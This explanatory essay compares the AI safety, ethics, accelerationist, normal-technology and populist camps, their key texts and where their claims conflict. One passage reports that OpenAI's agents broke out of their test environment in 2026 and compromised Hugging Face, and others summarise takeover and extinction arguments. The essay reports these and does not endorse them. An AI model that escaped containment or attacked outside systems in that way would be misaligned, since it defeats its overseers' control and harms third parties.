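# What AI safety, AI ethics and accelerationist camps share and where they disagree

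## The camps and the questions they argue about

Public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) policy intensified after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and commentators have often sorted participants into three camps. The AI safety camp worries mainly that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. The AI ethics camp worries mainly about harm AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated corporate power. Accelerationists believe that faster AI development is good on balance and that most regulation of it is harmful. Other groups have since joined the debate. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, describes many competing voices and ideologies.

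All sides use a few of the same terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, though writers set different thresholds. The interview study *Big Picture AI Safety*, for instance, asked about AI that could do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in all relevant fields. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its makers or users intend, or in line with human values. Hype means claims about AI's current or near-future abilities that go beyond the evidence.

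### The three camps

The safety camp took shape online. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined a mailing list of technology enthusiasts as a teenager in the 1990s. He wanted superintelligence as soon as possible but came to fear it over the following years, and his readers gathered on the forum LessWrong. The camp also grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. Its leading thinkers began to give more weight to the interests of future people, and by 2019 they ranked out-of-control AI as the century's most pressing existential threat. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* reports that the movement's biggest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has put more than $530 million into the cause since 2016. Justen discloses working for a journalism centre that the same funder supports. After ChatGPT, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,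 two of the scientists behind modern AI, publicly backed the camp, and its concerns grew to include job loss and concentrated power as well as extinction. It asks governments for binding rules on the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, and some of its members want a ban on superintelligence.

The ethics camp emerged from universities and AI companies' research teams in the mid-2010s, and studies of racial bias in facial recognition and prison-sentencing software strengthened it. Timnit Gebru, who studied bias at Google until the company fired her in 2020, is a leading figure, along with Margaret Mitchell, Meredith Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. Its institutions include the AI Now Institute and an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*,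 a 2023 essay that sides with this camp, describes harms the camp opposes, such as policing that falls hardest on people of colour, software that marks down women's résumés, and traumatic, low-paid work done for OpenAI by contractors in Kenya. The essay calls for transparency in AI development, legal standards for what AI does, and a publicly run AI project to compete with the private ones. Justen thinks the camp has since merged into a broader left-leaning opposition to AI that also objects to its use of water, energy and copyrighted work. Justen observes that people in this coalition tend to despise AI products more than people who think AI may end the world do.

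Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in late 2022. The anonymous account that popularised it argued from physics that the universe favours civilisations that capture and use more energy, that AI is the next step, and that people should help it along even if intelligence ends up on non-biological hardware. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others spread milder versions, arguing on more familiar grounds that delay means lost lives and missed discoveries. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* explains that accelerationists therefore say people today owe it to future generations to speed up AI research. Accelerationists also suspect that safety rules protect large companies from small ones. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) quotes Andreessen's warning of a "cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors". Fewer people use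 the e/acc label now, but the outlook survives in the "Tech Right", whose best-known member in government is David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The Tech Right wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides the states' AI laws (preemption).

### Normal technology and the populists

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton fit none of the three camps. In an April 2025 essay, they argued that AI is a "normal technology" that will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and can stay under human control. They had already complained in 2023 that a call to pause AI training "distracts from the real issues", as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted. People in the ethics camp also make this distraction argument, that attention to existential risk reduces attention to harms AI already causes. The normal-technology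 view has no movement behind it, and Justen points out that nobody holds conferences or lobbies for it, but writers in the other camps often define their own position by how it differs from this one.

Populists joined the argument more recently and became important in 2025 and 2026. On the right they include Steve Bannon and the Missouri senator Josh Hawley. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* lists their fears as lost jobs, vast power in the hands of a tiny elite, and damage to families, children and local communities. It describes their proposals as sometimes vague, especially on labour; the clearer ones would limit minors' access to chatbots or restrict data centre construction. Their influence in Washington is hard to judge. A group called Humans First says it represents the base of Trump's movement, but a source told Axios (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026)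 that nobody in the group has any influence in the White House.

The left-wing populists draw money from tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Kate Gage of the Higher Ground Institute, who maps the US factions in *The AI Factions* (2026), writes that the other factions start by asking what AI is, while the populists start by asking who has power. On this analysis, most people are open to the technology but object to the oligarchy that comes with it. The populists therefore push for a moratorium on data centres as leverage for a wider settlement. In November 2026, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and all ten candidates whom two left-populist campaign groups targeted in the general election lost. Gage cautions that the candidates' losses deserve less weight than they seem to, because most of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats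 took more than 40 House seats from that party.

### Overlaps and splits

The number of camps depends on how people are grouped. Gage, who looks at money and policy, counts six. *AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used an AI model to sort about 740 Twitter accounts by their posts and found five. It splits the safety camp into a "pragmatic safety establishment" and people who put a high probability on doom, and it has no label for people who worry mainly about present harms. Some people also have ties to more than one camp. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly organised a LessWrong reading group before he co-founded the company, and he and Anna Brockman have since given $25 million to the Tech Right's main campaign network.

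Of the three camps, the safety camp has the best-documented internal views, and it is badly divided. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted to some degree the camp's standard story, in which a misaligned AI takes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Some said the movement had been wrong to support the leading AI companies, and some said it had been wrong to advocate a pause. The sample was small and left out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the historically influential organisation around Yudkowsky, so the real spread of opinion is probably wider.

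The sharpest quarrel is over whether people who fear advanced AI should help build it at Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, largely because they distrusted OpenAI on safety. Defenders say that only a company at the frontier can do the necessary alignment research, set a standard that rivals feel pressed to meet, and raise a credible alarm. Critics say Anthropic is one more company racing to build the technology it warns about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts most of the critics' premises but chose to work there anyway. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design the character of the company's AI model, Claude. He also put a double-digit probability on this technology destroying humanity's entire future, and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He supports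 the right kind of global prohibition on superintelligence until people know much more about how to build it safely.

The quarrel became public in 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that AI labs gamble with people's lives, and Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Within days, the chief executives of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. In November, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. A former OpenAI safety researcher told Nolan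 (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic responded that it wants companies to compete on safety. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, goes further than the protesters and wants the whole movement to hand leadership to "humanists".

Part of this disagreement is about how long a lead Anthropic would have over its rivals. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) interprets the company's plan as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 objects that the lead will probably be less than a month. Someone who shared all of CA23's fears but expected a two-year lead could still take a job at Anthropic.

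### When two camps really disagree

Two parties disagree when they give incompatible answers to the same question. For example, if one person expects people to lose control of advanced AI and another expects them to keep it, they cannot both be right. Answers about values can also be incompatible, even when no observation would decide between them. Much of the apparent disagreement between the camps does not meet this definition, because the parties have different priorities or use the same word in different senses.

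Researchers who work on biased hiring software and those who work on runaway AI don't necessarily disagree. They come into conflict over priorities when they compete for the same funding or legislative time and each side says its own problem should come first. AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group, made this kind of complaint in a 2025 position paper, citing the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to alignment-focused research. People also disagree about whether the two causes do compete for the same resources, as *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) notes.

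Priorities can also depend on a factual belief. A Semafor reporter wrote in 2023 that for anyone who believes AGI is close and will soon dominate the planet, all other concerns become secondary. For such a person, though not for everyone, the arrival of AGI is a crux, a question whose answer would change their view on the larger dispute. Bristow and colleagues argue that the camps differ in values whatever probability they put on catastrophe. In their account, safety research expresses a mainly utilitarian concern for the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics research prioritizes the people who carry the heaviest burdens now. They infer this from what the two groups work on, which is weaker evidence than asking them. If the inference is correct, agreement about AGI would not settle the whole dispute.

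The camps' different uses of the word "safety" also cause trouble. "AI safety" once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*. In Gage's glossary, "safety" now means extinction risk to the safety camp, bias and discrimination to the ethics camp, child safety to the populist right, and regulatory capture in disguise (rules that serve the big companies) to the Tech Right. So a person who says safety gets too little money and a person who says it gets too much may both be right. The remedy is to drop the word, have each side say what it means, and see whether they still disagree.

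A shared word can hide a dispute as easily as it can create one. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) remarked that everyone claims to support AI safety, much as everyone claims to support election integrity. "Alignment" is similarly ambiguous because it leaves open whose goals count and how to combine them when they conflict. An engineer may call a credit-scoring model aligned because it does what the bank wants, while a rejected applicant may have good reason to disagree.

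Some disagreements over a word are real and remain after people spell out what they mean by it. Bristow and colleagues borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept that people share and their rival conceptions of it. Nearly everyone wants justice, for example, but people differ over what it requires. If the camps share a concept of safe AI as AI that does no serious harm to people, they can still disagree about which harms are serious and which are likely. Spelling out the terms makes that disagreement easier to see.

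### Five questions

Most of what the camps say against one another answers one of five questions.

1. **How capable will AI become, and how soon?** This is a matter of fact about the future, and the normal-technology view parts from the safety camp here first.
2. **Can people keep control of it?** Bristow and colleagues call this arguably one of the root differences between the ethics and safety camps. Safety researchers generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build agents beyond all control; ethics researchers think the chance negligible for the foreseeable future.
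3. **Whose harms and benefits should weigh most?** Candidates include people whom algorithms already mistreat, workers, children, patients waiting for a cure, and everyone who might live later.
4. **Who should decide how AI is built and used?** The left-wing populists start here. So does a good deal of accelerationist writing, which fears regulators more than it fears companies.
5. **How much evidence should governments have before they act?** Some in the safety camp say that a superintelligence would move too fast for anyone to react, so prevention has to come first. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replies that people will see the dangers coming and have time to change course. Their answers here lean heavily on their answers about speed and control.

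No single kind of evidence bears on all five questions. A camp's writings show what its leading members say about capability and control and which questions they skip, but not how many followers agree. Philosophical analysis can distinguish real disagreements from verbal ones and identify the assumptions in arguments about values or caution, but it cannot establish whether AGI is near. Structured debates, in which opponents look together for the points that would change their minds, can locate a disagreement precisely, though only for the few participants. The record of past predictions is most relevant to capability and speed, and less relevant to control because a forecast of permanent catastrophe can come true only once.

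Surveys can measure how many people hold a given answer to any of the five questions, and co-authorship data show who works with whom but not why. Testing the distraction argument takes other methods, because it claims that attention to one issue causes another to be neglected. Experiments can test whether framing, the choice of which aspects of an issue to emphasize, changes what individual readers worry about. Records of news coverage, funding and government attention can show whether one issue rose as another fell, which suggests but doesn't prove that the first pushed out the second. Fights over particular laws mostly show where people stand on who should decide and how much evidence is enough, since a vote forces them to choose. These fights are poor evidence of shared belief, because people can support the same law while disagreeing about most other things. For example, Axios reported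 in August 2026 that Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had been looking for common ground on AI surveillance with libertarian Republicans, but the two groups agree on little else.

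## What each camp's writings assume about AI's power and about hype

Leading members of every camp have published letters, books or manifestos that say how powerful they expect AI to become and whether they think its makers exaggerate. These texts are good evidence of what those leaders will defend in public, chiefly about capability, control and who should decide, but much weaker evidence of what their followers believe. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) conceded that not everyone who signed its call for a pause fully agreed with it. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a 2023 LessWrong post, reported surveys finding that perhaps 15% of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorsed the founder's apparent willingness to see humanity die out.

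### What the texts claim

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and had 27,565 signatures by early May. The institute based its case on the claim that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". It asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, or become minds that outnumber and outsmart their makers.

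Two months later the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it alongside Hinton and Bengio. The statement gives no date, mechanism or policy, which helps explain how so many different people could sign it.

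In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain how they think a superintelligence would kill everyone. Engineers create a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they can't tell from those numbers what the system will end up pursuing. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced a species that invented contraception. They argue that a superintelligence whose goals had drifted in the same way would have uses for the planet's matter and energy that left no room for people, and would be capable enough to carry them out. They decline to predict when anyone will build one, and they want an international treaty to prevent it. Soares signed the pause letter, but Yudkowsky refused because he thought it asked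 for too little.

The ethics camp's best-known paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), is older than all of these and was behind Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. In it, Emily Bender, Gebru and two colleagues described a language model as a system that strings words together based on how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning and can get it badly wrong. One of the paper's examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as a call to attack. The paper also covers the energy that large models use and the over-representation of dominant groups in their training text.

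The pause letter cited that paper as evidence for its own case. Gebru, Bender and colleagues objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They accused the institute of "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds, and named worker exploitation, data theft, synthetic media and concentrated power as the real problems. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the same case in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" as a marketing label for a jumble of automation products, and think that people who promise paradise and people who predict doom are promoting the same story. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) focuses less on what the software can't do than on how employers, landlords and governments use AI on people who have no say in it, while talk of coming AGI excuses the companies from showing results today.

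The accelerationist label e/acc spread in late 2022, but The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces it to a tweet that May by "Beff Jezos", whom Forbes later identified as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer. That July, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out the movement's argument from physics. It argues that life is one way for matter to capture energy, that intelligence is a faster one, and that capitalism is a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whatever uses them well. It also borrows the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies among its members, and argues that regulation slows adaptation by reducing variety.

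Fisher's theorem describes how fast selection works, but it gives no reason to welcome what selection favours. One reader replied to the post by describing a doctor who leaves a woman's cancer untreated because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil.

Marc Andreessen relies less on physics in his arguments. His essay "Why AI Will Save the World", published by his venture capital firm a16z in June 2023, describes AI as an ordinary computer program that people own and control, and as quite possibly the best thing civilisation has ever made. Four months later, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen 2023) predicted an "intelligence takeoff" and called deaths that a suppressed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The manifesto ends with a list of patron saints, headed by Beff Jezos and bayeslord.

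Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing a method from building products on it and from organisations learning to use those products. They expect the last stage to take decades, regardless of progress in the laboratory. They also class electricity as a normal technology, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

The table compares all these texts on six claims. "Silent" means the text's argument doesn't depend on the claim. The safety texts come first, then the ethics texts, the accelerationist texts and the normal-technology essay.

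| Text | AI will soon match people at most cognitive work | Its effects will be enormous | It cannot be stopped | Present systems are oversold | Companies' warnings serve their interests | AI concentrates power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter | accepts | accepts | rejects | silent | silent | silent |
| Center for AI Safety, extinction statement | silent | accepts | silent | silent | silent | silent |
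| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It* | silent | accepts | rejects | silent | silent | silent |
| *Stochastic Parrots* | silent | silent | rejects | accepts | silent | accepts |
| Gebru and colleagues, reply to the pause letter | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts | silent | accepts |
| Bender and Hanna, *The AI Con* | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| AI Now, *Artificial Power* | rejects | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
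| First e/acc posts | silent | accepts | accepts | silent | silent | silent |
| a16z, "Why AI Will Save the World" | silent | accepts | accepts | silent | accepts | rejects |
| Andreessen, manifesto | silent | accepts | rejects | silent | silent | rejects |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* | rejects | accepts | rejects | accepts | silent | accepts |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. The Future of Life Institute's letter objects to "unelected tech leaders" deciding everyone's future, which comes close to a complaint about concentrated power, but its argument doesn't depend on that objection. Gebru and colleagues are marked "rejects" on enormous effects because they dismiss both utopia and apocalypse as fantasy, though they consider the present damage serious.

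As the first column shows, only the pause letter plainly accepts that AI will soon match people at most cognitive work, although outsiders often think the whole argument is about that belief. The ethics writers spend the most effort on this claim, because they want to deny it. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a treaty depends on superintelligence arriving eventually, and it is the same whether that takes three years or thirty, though a much longer wait would leave more time to find a better method. Andreessen's argument depends on AI being very useful.

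### What safety and accelerationists share

Safety and accelerationist writers agree that AI's effects will be enormous, and none of their texts contains a complaint that present systems are oversold. Both positions rest on the belief that power over the world comes from intelligence. Andreessen calls intelligence the engine of all progress. Yudkowsky and Soares think it explains why people control the planet and other animals don't, and conclude that something smarter would take over from people.

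Yudkowsky doubts that he and Beff Jezos disagree about facts at all. According to *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, he thinks they expect the same actions to lead to the same outcomes, but Jezos considers a universe full of machine intelligence good and Yudkowsky considers it terrible. If that were right, no forecast or experiment could settle their disagreement.

It is probably only half right. Some readers of the post protested that Jezos doesn't expect a murderous AI, because he trusts markets and evolution to favour minds worth having. The e/acc notes do make this prediction. They dismiss the worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences because these would lose out to conscious ones. Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe this, and neither side has much evidence. So the two men disagree about whether competition left to itself produces minds worth having, which is a question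 of fact. They also differ in values, since the notes express no particular loyalty to biological life.

Andreessen doesn't fit Yudkowsky's description either. He writes that machines work for people and always will, and that an AI has no more wants than a toaster. He agrees with the safety camp about how much AI will change the world but rejects its account of what AI is. Accelerationists who share his view and those who share Jezos's could campaign together against the same law while expecting incompatible futures.

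Accelerationists are least consistent about whether AI can be stopped. The e/acc manifesto, as quoted in Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising*, holds that the engine of technology and capital "cannot be stopped", yet the e/acc notes warn that over-regulation slows progress. Andreessen's June essay compares AI to air and claims that only a totalitarian world government could suppress it. His later manifesto blames the precautionary principle (the rule that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe) for halting civilian nuclear power, and the same caution could presumably stop data centres.

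The best way to reconcile these statements is to read them as claims about countries. One government can slow its own companies, but the work will go on elsewhere. In his essay, Andreessen calls Chinese dominance the greatest risk of all, and in September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, used the same argument against a pause. The safety camp's answer is a treaty. The Future of Life Institute lists human cloning, editing of heritable genes, research that makes viruses more dangerous, and eugenics as technologies that society has already paused. These examples show that restraint is possible, but they are weak precedents because none promised anything like the money or military advantage that governments now expect from AI.

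### What ethics writers share with accelerationists, and with the safety camp

The ethics camp and the accelerationists make similar criticisms of the fear that AI could cause human extinction. Andreessen calls the idea "non-scientific", asks what observation would refute it, and compares the people who hold it to an apocalypse cult. Gebru and colleagues describe the risks as hypothetical and the outlook behind the fear as a dangerous ideology. Both camps insist that responsibility lies with people, because a program isn't an agent, and both suspect that the fear serves someone's interests.

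The demand for a testable hypothesis was fair in 2023. Parts of the safety argument have since become testable, especially the claim that capable systems will act outside the limits their makers set. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident was far short of extinction and doesn't confirm that a superintelligence would kill anyone, but it weakens Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster. His own forecast of an endless upward spiral is at least as hard to refute as the fears he criticizes.

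Their agreement does not extend to what should be done. Ethics writers want companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Andreessen treats the safety and ethics camps as one. He lists "tech ethics" and "existential risk" together among the enemy's ideas, and in his June essay he classes worries about hate speech and misinformation as a second variety of doom. He also counts "AI ethicist" among the professions in which people are paid to be frightened.

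Ethics and safety writers are much closer on what to do about companies. Gebru and colleagues endorse the pause letter's call for watermarks that identify synthetic media, and its remark about unelected tech leaders. The Future of Life Institute also asked for audits, liability when AI causes harm and new regulators, all of which would also fit in an ethics paper. Neither side accepts that the technology's course is fixed. Gebru and colleagues write that the race is not "a preordained path", and the institute's request for a pause assumed that the course could be changed.

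Their complaint that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms is too strong. The letter's first question is about propaganda and untruth, and its watermarking proposal, which they praise, is aimed at the synthetic media they say it ignores. But they are right that it doesn't mention the workers who label data, the artists whose work companies took, or the few firms that profit. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrots paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people don't have.

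Writers in the ethics camp also disagree with each other, though seldom openly. Some mainly argue that AI doesn't work, while others argue that it works well enough and gives power to the wrong people. Bender and Hanna lean towards the first view and AI Now towards the second. Gebru and colleagues make both arguments within two pages, first mocking companies "claiming to build" digital minds and then pointing to immigrants who face digital border walls.

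One person can consistently hold both views. A manager may replace staff with a chatbot that does the job badly, and the staff still lose their jobs. But progress in AI affects the two complaints differently. Early researchers criticised facial recognition because it misidentified dark-skinned women far more often than white men. Someone who objected only to the errors should welcome a more accurate system, while someone who objected to police tracking people through a city should like it less. The view that AI doesn't work has also become outdated faster. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is useless, but if anything it strengthens the case of critics who worry about who owns the technology.

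### Are extinction warnings advertising?

The accusation that extinction warnings are really publicity takes several forms, which need different evidence. The simplest is commercial. A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. When the pause letter appeared, Bender wrote that its wilder questions were hype that helped AI builders sell their products. Mitchell's version was that the letter's story about AI "benefits the supporters of FLI", the institute behind the letter, whose major donors include the Musk Foundation.

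A chief executive could plausibly warn of mass death from AI in order to promote the technology. Such a warning is an unlikely way to attract customers, but it might convince an investor or a defence ministry that whoever owns AI will own everything else. Promotion is a poor explanation for the warnings of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to shut the industry down, or of Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely.

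The worry is also older than the companies. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, fifteen years before OpenAI existed. The idea therefore can't have begun as marketing for today's firms. Fear of what others would do with advanced AI in fact helped persuade the founders of OpenAI, and then Anthropic, to set up their companies. This history doesn't show how firms use the idea now, since a company can adopt an old and sincere worry because it is good for business.

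A better test is whether the labs give anything up to back their warnings. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack, and pausing costs money. Yet Pachocki's warning came the same week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted as a leap towards AGI. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, observed that technology firms have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts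 and other states.

Bores's point weakens one form of the accusation but strengthens another. Andreessen's form is regulatory capture, which he takes from the economists' story of Baptists and bootleggers. During Prohibition in the United States, Baptists wanted alcohol banned because they thought it wicked, and so did bootleggers, who got rich selling it illegally. Andreessen thinks large AI companies are the bootleggers and will use the public's fear to obtain rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. He cites as a precedent the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to deal with banks that were too big to fail, and those banks are now much bigger.

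If the large companies want regulatory capture, we would expect them to lobby for demanding rules. Altman did something like that in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. If the warnings are only publicity, the companies would issue them and then fight any binding rule, which is what Bores describes. Both motives could be at work, since a firm can favour rules that hurt its rivals and oppose rules that hurt itself. But critics who treat every warning as proof of capture, and every lobbying campaign against regulation as proof that the warnings are insincere, have a theory that no company behaviour could count against.

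Andreessen writes that anyone who receives a salary or grant for fostering panic about AI is probably a bootlegger. By that standard, readers should also discount his optimism, because his firm invests in AI companies and he ends the June essay by promising that it will back as many of their engineers as it can. Readers would do better to judge the arguments on their merits, as he advises a few paragraphs after the bootlegger remark.

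The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay to describe criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims as true and then warns about them. The term doesn't imply bad faith. The pause letter fits the definition rather well. To support its statement that AI was becoming human-competitive, it cites OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. For the claim that the labs themselves acknowledge the risks, it cites interviews with Altman and Hassabis.

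An argument that depends on a company's account of its own product has a real weakness, but its conclusion may still be true if the company wasn't exaggerating. Critics can't establish exaggeration just by pointing to who wrote the report. The term also applies to more than one camp. Vinsel's original targets included Shoshana Zuboff, a critic of technology companies who, he thought, believed far too much of what those companies told advertisers about their power to steer behaviour. An ethics writer who relies on a vendor's forecast to warn that AI will soon put most office workers out of a job is doing the same thing. The "doesn't work" critics are the least likely to do this, but they run a greater risk of underestimating what the systems can do.

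### The argument from common ancestry

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the promise and the fear of AGI have the same source. *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) takes its acronym from the seven outlooks it groups together: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They contend that its followers are driving the race to build AGI, whether they say they are worried or excited about it.

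The recent history that the safety and accelerationist camps share is well documented. The mailing list that Yudkowsky joined as a teenager belonged to the Extropians, a group formed around 1990 whose members looked forward to life extension, space settlement and machine minds. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* the pause letter cites, also wrote there, as did the economist Robin Hanson. Accelerationists have inherited many of the same hopes. Andreessen wants 50 billion people on Earth and then more on other planets, and Jezos wants intelligence to move beyond biology and spread to the stars. One LessWrong commenter passed on a friend's description of the whole dispute as "transhumanist infighting". In *Effective obfuscation*, an essay in Citation Needed, the technology critic Molly White adds that effective altruists often ask for slower progress towards superintelligence but still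 push to develop it. That was less true by 2026, when part of the safety camp wanted a ban.

In 2023 James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh sharply criticized Gebru and Torres's acronym for lumping together people with opposed politics and treating their knowing one another as a conspiracy. The list of people who signed the extinction statement gives some support to the first half of that complaint. It includes the climate scientist Alan Robock, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. McKibben wrote a book against engineering human beings, so his worries about AI don't come from wanting to become posthuman.

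An idea's origin also doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed correlation and regression in large part to serve eugenics, and researchers now use both to show that hiring software discriminates. But origin does matter when someone cites the number of people who hold a view as evidence for it. If a thousand people fear superintelligence and most of them learned to from the same few websites, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of a thousand people who reached the conclusion separately. Origins can also reveal which questions a group never thought to ask, and the row of "silent" entries about power beside the safety texts is a fair example.

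Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on their genealogy. An engineer can test a bridge because it has a stated purpose and known loads. AGI is supposed to do everything, so nobody can specify the conditions under which it should work or test whether it does. They conclude that people should build narrow systems for defined tasks. The Future of Life Institute, which they count among their opponents, asked developers to make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Yudkowsky and Soares believe that no one using today's methods could meet that standard for a superintelligence.

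## Philosophical analyses of what the camps disagree about

Scholars began trying to reconcile the ethics and safety camps several years before ChatGPT, and most concluded that the two sides disagree less than they think. Some worked at institutes that study catastrophic risk, and nearly all wanted the quarrel to end, so they may have understated the differences. Their conclusion holds up fairly well for policy but less well for values.

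### "Near-term" and "long-term"

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) divided AI experts into "presentists", who want attention on existing AI, and "futurists", who want it on AI that could transform the world. Motives varied within each faction. Some futurists wanted to build human-level AI because it was the field's grand dream. Others reasoned from ethics that if every life counts equally, so do the lives of people not yet born, who may far outnumber those alive today. They cared about AI only because it might change the whole future, and would have worked on nuclear war for the same reason. Among the presentists, Kate Crawford was alarmed by racial bias in software that assesses criminals, but many researchers avoided talk of superintelligence because nobody could test claims about it and it might damage their reputations.

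Baum found it ironic that the belief that everyone counts equally, which makes racial bias wrong, also leads some futurists to neglect racial bias in favour of the far future.

He proposed a new distinction between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who develop it for society's benefit. This distinction made sense for computer science departments in 2018. It would not help much now, because Marc Andreessen and Timnit Gebru both say AI should benefit society but disagree about what that requires.

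Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the split a mistake. They argued that people who fear superintelligence have reason to care about today's policies and research directions, because these could greatly affect what happens once AI is far more capable. They also argued that people who work on privacy or bias could use the other side's forecasts. As an example of shared work, Baum had already cited a 2016 list, by Dario Amodei and others, of technical problems that cause AI systems to do unintended harm. Amodei said people from both factions had praised it.

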